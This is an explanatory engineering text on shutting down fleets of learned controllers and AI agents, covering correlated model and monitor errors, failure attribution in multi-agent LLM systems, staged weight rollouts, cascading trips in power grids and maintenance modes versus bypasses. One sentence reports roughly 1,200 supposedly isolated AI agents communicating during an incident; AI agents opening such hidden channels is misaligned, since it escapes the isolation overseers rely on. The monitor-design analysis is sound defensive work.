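Suppose a supplier switches to glossy boxes, and the policy on the twelve robot arms misjudges distances to shiny surfaces. The first glossy box reaches arm 3, which heads for its boundary. Its interlock trips, stops the arm, and sends the restraint signal, so the cell and site interlocks wait. Every interlock has worked as designed, but the other eleven arms run the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network) and will misjudge distances in the same way as more glossy boxes arrive.

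A change in the input, such as new packaging or lighting, can trigger a hidden flaw in the weights on every arm within minutes.

Errors can also pass from one controller to another. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ended up in the final answer. A monitor that checked only the final answer would have flagged the agent that wrote it, even if another agent had made the mistake.

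Copies of a model may also affect one another through unplanned channels. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, the testing organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated during an incident in July 2026.

### How well can anyone trace a failure?

Failure attribution is the search for the component that caused a failure. Researchers usually test attribution methods on records of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. A method must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

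Early automated methods were poor at locating the source of a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%.

Accuracy has improved since then. Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs from five sets, without giving any method the correct answer to the task. Their method had the highest average accuracy, 66.8% for identifying the agent and 57.6% for the step. It estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, checks whether the agent used that information properly, and picks the decisive step from the whole run. Identifying the connections between steps gave mixed results by itself. Checking how agents used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

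Accuracy varied widely around these averages. The method found the right step in 80.9% of runs where researchers had inserted an error into the Magentic-One system. On naturally occurring failures from a system of the same design, it found the right step in only 31.0%, and a simple binary search did equally well. The lower figure is the better guide for real sites, where failures occur naturally. The method identified the right agent in 58.6% of those natural failures, so an interlock that relied on it would stop the wrong agent about four times in ten.

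Failures are easier to trace when the records include everything each agent received as well as everything it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 failed runs recorded this way. With the full record, a method found the right step in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% from outputs alone. Re-running the system from suspected steps raised this to 33.3%. The method was given the correct answer to the task, which an interlock would not have. Without that answer, the 30.3% and 33.3% figures fell to 26.1% and 27.6%.

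A failure can be hard to locate because it can have more than one reasonable explanation. Suppose one agent reads an invoice for £1,000 as £10,000, and a second agent, which checks the figures, approves it. The first agent is at fault under Guo and colleagues' definition, but the checker is at fault under Chen and colleagues', because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. Experts don't fully agree even under a single definition. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that benchmarks should accept several answers, and finds that language models do well when scored that way.

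An interlock has to choose what to stop, so identifying the agent that caused a failure matters more than identifying the step. Identifying the agent is also easier. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found step accuracy markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it tested. These methods all analyse runs that have already failed. They can help people decide what to repair after a stop, but they are too unreliable for deciding how little of the system to stop.

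### How often different models make the same errors

Using several models protects a site only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that their errors overlap a great deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

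Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard approximation, *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* provide as much information as

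*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges, so these three were worth about 1.4.

Pairing one of the leading models with a smaller open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) reduced the error correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate (93.3%) than a vote of eleven mixed models (91.5%). Adding a model with less correlated errors therefore helps only if that model is also accurate enough.

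A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult medical cases, and most of them chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

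The exact size of the overlap is uncertain. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between models from six laboratories, but it used only 41 questions and reports that the figure depends on how the answers are graded. All of these studies tested answers or judgements by language models. Robot policies may overlap more or less, though policies trained on the same public demonstrations probably overlap a good deal.

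### What a shared cause does to two monitors

Reliability engineers describe common-cause failures with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole redundant group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values when components share an environment, design or maintenance. It uses 50% as a stressed case.

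Suppose each of two monitors misses a fraction *p* of faults, and a fraction *β* of those misses has a shared cause. Both monitors then miss a fault with a probability of about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term covers shared misses, and the second covers independent misses that happen to coincide. The table below shows the results for *p* = 1%. The last column assumes that a shared cause affects all three monitors.

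| Misses with a shared cause | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If two monitors each have a 1% miss rate and one miss in ten has a shared cause, their joint miss rate is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times what it would be if their misses were independent. Adding a third monitor then helps very little. Reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 5% helps much more, lowering the pair's joint miss rate to about 0.06%.

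If the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' tests each judge wrongly 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. This implies a beta factor of nearly 0.6, which is above the stressed case. The models were judging text, so the figure shouldn't be used directly in a calculation for robot monitors, but it suggests that 10% would be optimistic for two similar learned monitors.

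### Diverse monitors and sensors

The traditional remedy is to build the second monitor differently. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) gives the Space Shuttle as an example. Four of the Shuttle's computers ran the same software, so one design error could have affected all four. A fifth ran independently written software as a backup.

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote the program using various models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their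 failures had been independent. Many versions made the same mistake of calculating the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. Most of the improvement probably came from outvoting a few bad programs, since one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

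Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared adding a second model with adding a second camera in a driving simulator. Their measure counts both missed objects and false detections. One detector was right in 80.6% of cases. When they added a second type of detector, at least one of the two was right in 90.4%. Running the original detector on a second camera 30 cm to the side raised the figure only to 84.5%.

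The two detectors' errors were still far from independent. Both were wrong in 9.6% of cases, while the reported figures imply that independent errors would have coincided in at most about 3.4%. Closely related models did worse together than different ones. Two from the YOLO family reached 84.5%, while the best mixed pair reached 92.9%.

These percentages are also based on the assumption that the system knows which detector to trust. An interlock can avoid that choice by tripping when either detector finds an obstacle, but it will then have more spurious trips. Nagao and Machida's second camera was the same kind of sensor as the first and used the same model, so their result is little guide to the effect of adding a light curtain or a position sensor, which can fail in quite different ways.

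Using different models gives little protection if they all receive the same bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three reviewers that needed two votes to approve an action. When the reviewers shared the same faulty evidence, the panel approved unsafe actions about 97% of the time, whether or not the models differed. Separate sources of evidence cut this to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the reviewers' behaviour, so the numbers mostly reflect their assumptions, but the principle that checks need separate evidence is sound. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a real case in which two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue failed together because both imported the same definitions.

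A more elaborate panel did much better in He and Yu's *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026). Several models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, reviewed proposed changes to cloud systems. Unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3%. He and Yu wrote the 500 test scenarios themselves, so performance elsewhere may be worse. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, which is acceptable before a firewall change but far too slow for stopping a robot arm.

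Designers can reduce shared failures by choosing models that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar 38 models' answers were by compressing the answers together, then compared the models' errors on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing the least similar pairs therefore roughly halved the excess overlap, but a substantial amount remained.

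The most direct way to test whether two monitors fail together is to run both on the same recorded faults and count how often both miss. This takes many recordings, because even if the monitors never both miss in 3,000 independent faults, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. For a robot arm, the safest pairing is usually a learned monitor and a simple position limit with its own sensor, because the two have little in common.

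### Introducing new weights in stages

Installing new weights on a few arms first also limits a shared fault. Suppose a new version of the policy has a flaw that makes an arm trip about once every 500 hours of running. The first such trip would come after about 42 hours on average if all twelve arms ran the new version, and after about 500 hours, or three weeks, if only one did.

Staging therefore doesn't reduce the total operating time needed to find a flaw of this kind. It helps mainly when something would trigger the flaw on every arm at once, as the glossy boxes do, because one arm then goes wrong instead of twelve.

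The arms that still run the old version also provide a comparison. Suppose each arm normally trips spuriously about once in 100 hours. The chance of three or more spurious trips on one arm within 24 hours would then be only about 0.2%, so a flaw that caused trips that often would be noticeable within a day. A flaw that shows up once in 500 hours would be hard to notice among spurious trips, which are five times as common, so someone would have to investigate each trip to find it.

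If the new version of the controller runs on three arms in the same cell and they all start tripping, the cause could be the weights or something in that cell, such as the lighting. If it instead runs on one arm in each of three cells, and those arms trip while their neighbours keep working, the weights are the likely cause.

A staged rollout can miss a fault that appears only when many copies interact. It also stops helping once every arm has the new version, so a packaging change a month later could still affect all twelve arms.

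Returning to the previous version may not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. An older version of the arm policy, trained on much the same data, could easily misjudge glossy boxes too. The site needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same training.

### A switch for each model version

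The relays for arms, cells and the whole site stop arms by location. When the fault is in the weights, the operator or an automatic rule needs a switch that stops every arm running those weights, regardless of location. If one arm in each cell runs the new version, this switch stops three arms. The existing switches would require three separate arm stops or a stop of all twelve arms.

The switch needs an accurate record of which weights each arm is running. The software that loads the weights can create this record by calculating a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. The record shouldn't rely on the model's output to identify the version.

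If all twelve arms run the same weights, the version switch affects as many arms as a site stop, but the response can be milder. The motors, brakes and position sensors still work, so each arm can switch to its fallback controller and put down its load. This works only if the fallback doesn't use any part of the learned controller's network, such as its image-processing layers.

The pattern of trips can suggest which switch to use. If three different arms trip and each set of three is equally likely, the chance that they are the three with the new version is 1 in 220, and the chance that all three are in the same cell is 12 in 220, or about 5%. Three trips confined to the new version are therefore stronger evidence against the version than three trips in one cell are against the cell. This reasoning gets weaker as the number of possible groupings grows, because some grouping will eventually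 match by chance.

Arms that share weights may also share camera software, a calibration file or task instructions, and a fault in any of these would look much like a fault in the weights. A designer should list the shared components and provide a way to isolate or replace each one.

### Escalating when trips cluster

Tracing a shared fault takes too long to guide an immediate response, but an interlock can detect several trips close together. On the twelve-arm site, the site interlock can count restraint signals. It waits as usual after a single signal, but if three different arms send signals within 10 seconds, it stops waiting and triggers a wider response.

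The calculation behind this rule uses the same spurious trip rate of once per arm in 100 hours. After one arm trips, the other eleven should produce

11 × 10 ÷ 360,000 = 0.00031

spurious trips in the next 10 seconds, on average. The chance of two or more is roughly half the square of that number, which is about 5 in 100 million. Three trips together therefore point to a shared cause.

The site has about 1,050 spurious trips a year, so the three-trip rule would escalate by coincidence about once in 20,000 years. A two-trip rule would do so about once in three years, which many sites could accept in return for an earlier response. However, two neighbouring arms may trip because they bumped into each other, so a two-trip rule should count arms that share a workspace as one arm.

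Harmless events can also have a shared cause, so coincidence is not the main source of false escalations. A dip in the mains voltage or a forklift shaking the floor could trip several arms at once. At ATLAS, about three-quarters of safety events came from planned work. Engineers should measure how often trips cluster in normal operation before relying on the 20,000-year figure.

Escalation is most useful when a fault reaches the arms one after another. If glossy boxes reach all twelve arms and each arm's monitor independently misses 1% of faults, the chance that at least one monitor misses is about 11%. With site-level intervention after the third trip, the chance of a miss before then is about 3%. If all twelve arms fail within the same tenth of a second, escalation comes too late and each arm depends on its own interlock.

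A 10-second window also misses slower faults. Suppose a flaw trips each arm once every 10 hours. The site would have about one trip every 45 minutes, and three would rarely fall within 10 seconds. A second counter with a longer window and a higher threshold, such as ten trips in a day, can catch this. The site normally has about 2.9 spurious trips a day, and the chance of ten or more in a given day is about 0.08%. With the flaw, the tenth trip would come in less than eight hours on average.

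A site-wide stop can itself cause harm, so the site can slow every arm to 0.25 m/s or hand the arms to their fallback controllers instead of cutting power.

### Shared faults that no local monitor notices

Escalation is based on the number of trips, so it does nothing about a shared fault that causes no trips. Suppose all twelve interlocks use the same calibration file, and an error in the file makes every arm seem 10 cm further from its boundary than it is. Every interlock would then trip 10 cm too late, and none would give any earlier sign of a problem.

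Adding more local monitors of the same kind doesn't help. If twelve identical monitors each miss 1% of faults, and 10% of those misses have a cause that affects all twelve, about one fault in a thousand gets past every monitor. Twelve independent monitors would almost never all miss the same fault.

The site needs at least one check that shares as little as possible with the arm interlocks. A light curtain with its own wiring can detect an arm crossing a line without using the calibration file. For the invoice agents, a program could compare total payments with the bank's records. Neither check identifies the faulty component, but each can trigger a wider stop before any local interlock trips.

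An unusually quiet period can also be a warning. If the monitors average about 2.9 spurious trips a day, the chance of two days without one is about 0.3%. After such a gap, the operator should check whether someone has bypassed the monitors or changed a shared setting that made them less sensitive. Tracking the rate of spurious trips wouldn't reveal a danger that the monitors were never able to measure, because those trips would continue at the normal rate.

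## Preventing many correct trips from causing a larger failure

Trips can cluster because the units share a fault, but one trip can also cause the next. When a unit stops, its work, current or traffic shifts to its neighbours. If the extra load pushes a neighbour past its limit, that neighbour's interlock trips too, and the remaining units must carry even more. Engineers call this a cascade, and it can happen even when every interlock applies its own rule correctly.

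Suppose the twelve arms at the hypothetical site sort parcels from one conveyor, which delivers 102 a minute, or 8.5 per arm. Each arm has an overload interlock that trips above 10 parcels a minute to keep its motors from overheating. If one arm stops, the other eleven handle about 9.3 each and keep working. If two stop, the remaining ten would have to handle 10.2 each, so they all trip. A test that stops only one arm at a time would not reveal this.

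In general, *n* units that share a load *L* equally, each with a limit *c*, can lose *k* units without a cascade only if

*L* ≤ (*n* − *k*)*c*

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. An investigation organised by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that it was the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The sequence of events below comes mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

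Grid voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Spanish wind and solar plants generally absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less and the voltage rose at the other plants.

In the half hour before the blackout, operators damped two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and the voltage began to climb.

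| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to trip across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
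| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

An operator who recognised the first large trip as a warning had 19 seconds before the second and then about one second before the third. Spain's shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, had only about 58% of their capacity connected at 12:32, and people had to switch in the rest by hand. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) cites the final report's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow in the last 38 seconds and that only dynamic voltage control could have limited the rise.

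Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short, worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared for falling frequency, not rising voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, so it may have raised the voltage further. A site-wide backup can fail in the same way if its designer assumed that stopping more units always helps.

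Not all of the trips were correct. Power Magazine reports that some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the required level, and that some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. But even correct settings would have left very little margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so some plants could follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

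EPRI, an American electricity research institute, describes frequent earlier overvoltage disconnections in Spain and treats those during steady operation as symptoms of a systemic problem. The expert panel recommends that grid operators check every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, which would also be a good rule for a robot site.

### Data centres that disconnect together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid in the eastern United States. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes most of the loss to two automatic mechanisms that each worked as their owners intended but interacted badly.

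After a lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line, breakers cut the line off and then reclosed automatically, three times at each end, in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so the area had six voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 ms. Some data centres count such drops and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them manually. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and did not return for hours.

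The grid absorbed the loss easily. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7% above nominal, and operators lowered the voltage by removing capacitors. The loss was so large because the counters all measured the same voltage drops and so reached three together. From the times NERC gives, no single minute contained more than four drops, so a counter set to five would not have acted, provided the equipment could tolerate the extra drops. A software agent's automatic retries could similarly trip an interlock that counts failures, so whoever chooses the number of retries should know how many failures trip it.

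A larger event on 22 July 2026 did cascade. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring areas, reports that data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally. This raised the voltage, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Enforceable rules on how long such sites must stay connected through a disturbance are not expected until 2027.

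### The race between a relay and a correction

Alalem Albustami and colleagues calculate how much fast correction a grid needs to prevent an overvoltage cascade. Each plant in their simulations has a relay, the device that decides when to disconnect it, with three settings:

- The pickup is the voltage that starts a timer, here 1.10 times nominal.
- The delay is how long the timer runs before the relay trips.
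- The reset level is the voltage below which the timer returns to zero.

Once the voltage passes pickup, a correction has until the end of the delay to bring it below the reset level. The simulations assume these latencies, meaning the time before each correction starts to act:

| Correction | Latency |
|---|---|
| STATCOM, an electronic device that absorbs or supplies reactive power | 20 ms |
| New voltage target for a conventional generator | 50 ms |
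| New reactive power target for a plant | 100 ms |
| Electronically controlled reactor | 150 ms |
| Manually switched reactor | 30 s |

For a single correction of size *q*, let *p*(*t*) be the voltage rise that the event causes, *g*(*t*) the reduction per unit of correction achieved by time *t*, and *h* the gap between the original voltage and the reset level. A relay that picks up immediately can be saved only if, at some moment before its delay ends,

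*p*(*t*) − *g*(*t*)*q* < *h*

*g*(*t*) is zero until the correction's latency has passed, so the size of *q* makes no difference before then. If the relay's delay is shorter than the latency of the fastest correction, no reserve can prevent the trip unless the voltage falls back on its own. Preventing it requires action before the event, such as lengthening the delay or lowering the voltage.

The study tested four grid models under stress. With relay delays of up to 20 ms, each grid had 6 to 15 combinations of relay and event that no correction could handle. With delays of 160 ms or more, the available corrections could handle every combination. With a delay of 1 second, the voltage fell back in time without correction in 255 of the 549 combinations.

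In one case, a large customer disconnects from a standard test grid with 39 connection points, or buses, and the voltage at one plant immediately jumps past pickup. With no correction, that plant's relay trips after 0.16 seconds and nine more plants follow. An older rule by two of the same researchers is meant to keep every relay below pickup, which is impossible here because the voltage jumps before any correction can act. That rule sets the correction at 17 MVAr (the unit of reactive power) to protect the other plants, but all ten still trip. The new rule allows the relay to pick up as long as it resets in time. It sets the correction at 48 MVAr, which resets the relay 28 ms before its timer runs out, and no plant trips.

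Across 108 simulated events with delays of 0.16 and 1 second, relays tripped 1,363 times without correction, 227 times under the older rule and never under the new one. These counts cover only the first 2 seconds after each event, and only relays whose reset level equals their pickup level.

Faster correction doesn't always help much. In the 39-bus case, the correction needed for this event alone stayed at 31 MVAr until latency reached 120 ms, tripled at 140 ms, and became impossible at 160 ms, when latency equalled the relay delay. In another case, voltage rose slowly after a plant tripped, and raising the latency from 0 to 300 ms increased the reserve needed by only 5%, while lengthening the relay delay from 0.16 to 1 second cut it by 62%. A designer therefore needs to know whether the neighbours will face a jump or a slow rise in voltage before paying for faster equipment.

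### Where the result breaks down

Many relays reset at a lower voltage than their pickup. This hysteresis, which earlier stopped two controllers from switching back and forth, makes recovery harder here. Suppose the voltage is 1.09 and an event raises it to 1.11. If the relay resets at its pickup of 1.10, the correction has to lower the voltage by just over 0.01. If it resets at 98% of pickup, or 1.078, the correction has to lower the voltage by more than 0.032, to below its level before the event.

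On the 39-bus grid with 0.16-second relays, this hysteresis raised the reserve from 48 to 187 MVAr. When Alalem Albustami and colleagues sized the corrections without allowing for hysteresis, relays on that grid tripped 53 times. Corrections sized for the right reset level prevented every trip on that grid. On another grid, one relay still tripped when the delay was 1 second, even though the calculation had covered it. The researchers did not simulate the other two grids with hysteresis.

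Small measurement errors matter nearly as much. When the true pickup was below the assumed value by 0.5% of nominal voltage, 81 trips occurred on the 39-bus grid and 402 on a 2,000-bus grid. The smallest corrections also leave little time to spare. In 11 of 14 cases, an extra 20 to 80 ms of latency caused a trip to recur. In five of the 21 corrections simulated for 30 seconds, plants tripped after the 2-second window ended.

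Under a simpler rule, each plant absorbed as much reactive power as it could, starting 100 ms after its own relay picked up, without needing to identify the event. In tests on two grids, no plant tripped within 30 seconds, even in events that the main method could not cover. On the 39-bus grid, the rule used 1.6 to 1.8 times as much reactive power as the smallest corrections. When plants waited a full second before acting, some tripped.

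These results all come from grids that the researchers deliberately stressed. With slightly larger voltage margins, the 2,000-bus grid had no relays at risk. The models also leave out fast electrical effects that could change the results below about 100 ms.

### Settings for learned controllers

None of these studies involved learned controllers, so applying them to robots or software agents is an inference. It is reasonable where stopping one system moves a measurable load to its neighbours, but weaker where nobody knows how a trained model will behave under the extra load, because the grid calculation relies on a known response.

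An overload interlock can wait for a correction if the equipment can withstand the overload in the meantime. Suppose slowing the conveyor brings every arm's load back under its limit within 2 seconds at worst. A 3-second delay on the overload interlocks would then prevent the cascade with a second to spare. However, a motor with a real jam would also heat up for those 3 seconds, so the designer has to check the delay against the motor's rating.

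Adding an instant trip at a higher level limits that damage. If a whole cell stops, the other eight arms must each handle 12.75 parcels a minute. Setting this trip at the equivalent of 15 parcels a minute would leave room for that overload and still stop a badly jammed motor at once.

The same delay would be a mistake on an interlock that protects people. In the earlier calculation, raising the total delay from 100 to 500 ms meant that an arm had to trip 1.28 m before the boundary instead of 0.32 m. The delay should be added to the neighbours' overload interlocks, and the position interlock should stay fast.

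If the motors can't tolerate 3 seconds of overload, the site needs a preventive measure. Running the conveyor at 80 parcels a minute all the time would let any one cell stop without overloading the other eight arms, but it would cut output by 22%.

Reset levels need as much care as delays. After two arms stop, the conveyor has to slow to just under 100 parcels a minute if the overload timers reset at 10 per arm, but to under 80 if they reset at 8, even though the site was running normally at 102 before the event. The timer can therefore reset close to its pickup level, while the condition for restarting a tripped arm stays stricter.

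A timer that resets too easily can fail to trip when it should. An arm that was repeatedly overloaded for 2.9 seconds and then recovered for a tenth of a second would never trip, although its motors would be overheating almost all the time. Estimating the accumulated heat instead of resetting the timer to zero avoids this.

Staggering the stops works best when each stop reduces the strain on the systems still running. If twenty software agents are overloading one database, stopping them a few at a time may show that stopping five is enough. With the arms, each stop makes things worse for the rest, so staggering alone only slows the cascade, though this can give the conveyor time to respond. But if the arms stop half a second apart, the last of twelve waits 5.5 seconds longer than the first, and its motors have to survive that delay if the fault is real.

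Reducing an arm's workload is usually better than stopping it, at least for overloads. If an overheating arm slows to 6 parcels a minute instead of stopping, its neighbours take over much less work. Four arms could slow down this way without overloading the other eight, which would each handle 9.75 parcels a minute, whereas only one arm could stop completely. A jammed or erratic arm could do more damage while it keeps moving, so the reduced mode needs a full stop as a backup and a limiter outside the learned controller.

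Reducing a machine's output should not also remove support that the rest of the system needs. When the Spanish plants produced less power, they also absorbed less reactive power, although the rest of the grid needed them to keep absorbing it. Similarly, if two robot arms are carrying something together, slowing one must not loosen its grip. A site also should not apply its strongest correction to every event. When Alalem Albustami and colleagues applied one correction in full after every event on the 2,000-bus grid, some voltages fell to 39% of nominal.

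A cap on how many arms may stop at once would address the cascade. With the conveyor at 102 parcels a minute, the cap for overload trips would be one, and a second overheating arm would slow down instead of stopping. But the second arm may have a real fault, so the cap should lapse after a few seconds, by which time the conveyor should have slowed. The cap should never block a trip that protects people, and the learned controller should have no way to invoke it.

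The layout can cap the number of arms an overload stops, without any software. If each cell of four arms had its own conveyor delivering 34 parcels a minute, an overload could not spread beyond that cell. But one stopped arm would leave the other three with 11.3 parcels a minute each, so a single trip would stop the whole cell unless its conveyor slowed in time. With the shared conveyor, a cascade takes two trips to start but stops all twelve arms.

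## Trading selectivity for speed during maintenance and model changes

A narrow stop makes sense during normal operation, when nobody is near the machinery. When someone is repairing live equipment, or a site has just installed a new model, a faster and wider stop may be worth the lost output. Electricians already make this trade with a maintenance switch.

### The electrical maintenance switch

In the building described earlier, time grading makes the main breaker wait 0.5 seconds so that a lower breaker can clear a fault first. A maintenance switch removes that wait, so if an electrician causes a short circuit, the main breaker opens as fast as it can. But a fault elsewhere that a branch breaker would normally have cleared alone can now black out the whole building.

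In the usual version, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Arc energy reduction requirements for low-voltage equipment*, a worker turns a switch on the equipment, which sends a signal that lowers the instant-trip threshold of the next breaker upstream. The signal has to go upstream because a breaker can't protect someone working on its own supply terminals, which stay live when it opens.

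In an example from SEL, an American maker of protective relays, shortening an arc from 770 ms to 83 ms cuts a worker's exposure from 14.8 to 1.7 calories per square centimetre. The time falls by a factor of 9.3 and the energy by a factor of 8.7, which roughly fits the rule that arc energy is proportional to voltage, current and duration. SEL was comparing ordinary overcurrent protection with its own light-sensing relays, not the two positions of a maintenance switch, but a shorter arc releases less heat whichever device shortens it.

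Even 1.7 is above 1.2, the level at which SEL expects a curable second-degree burn, so the worker still needs protective clothing. At the same rate of heating, the arc would have to end within about 59 ms to stay below 1.2. No change of settings could achieve that, because the breaker itself takes 80 of the 83 ms.

SEL also points out that its light sensors are always on, so nobody has to change a setting before or after the work. The argument is fair, though SEL makes it to sell sensors. The sensors detect only arcs inside the cabinet, so the breaker can trip quickly for those and still wait for faults further away. Similarly, a robot cell could have a sensor that detects people and permits fast, wide stops only while someone is inside. A maintenance mode is most useful where no such sensor exists, or where the reason for caution is something a sensor can't detect, such as new weights.

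### What the US code requires

Section 240.87 of the National Electrical Code, the model code for electrical installations in the United States, covers circuit breakers rated at 1,200 amperes or more, or adjustable to that level. The owner must provide at least one of seven ways to clear an arc quickly:

- zone selective interlocking
- differential relaying, which trips when the current entering a section doesn't match the current leaving it
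- a maintenance switch with a local status indicator
- an active arc-flash mitigation system, such as one with light sensors
- an instantaneous trip setting
- an instantaneous override, a fixed current above which the breaker always trips at once
- an approved equivalent

The chosen method must respond to less current than an arc would draw. An arc draws less current than a solid short circuit because it adds resistance. A qualified person must also test the system on site when it is first installed and keep a written record.

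This wording comes from the 2023 edition, and the rule is probably much the same in the current 2026 edition. While drafting the 2026 edition, a panel of NFPA (2024), the fire-safety organisation that publishes the code, rejected proposals to lower the threshold to 1,000 or 800 amperes because it found no technical justification for them. Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure* mentions only changes to terminology and product listing for this part of the code. States adopt new editions separately, so site operators have to check which one applies.

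The code does not accept turning down a breaker's trip setting by hand before a job, even though the electrical effect is essentially the same. As Consulting-Specifying Engineer explains, the worker may adjust the wrong breaker, or a colleague may notice the odd setting and change it back. An engineer who edits a robot's speed limit in a configuration file for an afternoon runs the same risks. A named mode with its own switch and display is harder to undo by accident.

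The NFPA panel rejected a proposal to require the status indicator to be in the same enclosure as the breaker. One reason was that owners may want the indicator outside the area an arc could reach, where a worker can check the mode before approaching.

### Maintenance modes and bypasses

A maintenance mode strengthens protection, while a bypass removes it. They are easy to confuse because both temporarily change how an interlock behaves and technicians use both during repairs. Some software monitoring tools add to the confusion by using "maintenance window" for a period when alerts are switched off, which is a bypass. An engineer who opens one to install a new model silences the alarms when they are most likely to matter.

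The two need nearly opposite rules.

| | Maintenance mode | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The interlock trips sooner and stops more | The interlock ignores a sensor or a limit |
| Who can switch it on | Anyone working in the zone | Only someone with authority, for one named sensor or limit |
| Who can switch it off | Someone who has checked that the reason for it has ended | Anyone, once the machine can stop safely |
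| When the time runs out | An alarm, then a controlled stop if nobody responds | Protection returns automatically |
| Display | A lamp that lights when the mode is active | A lamp that goes out when any protection is missing |
| If someone forgets it | Extra spurious trips | Possible failure on demand |

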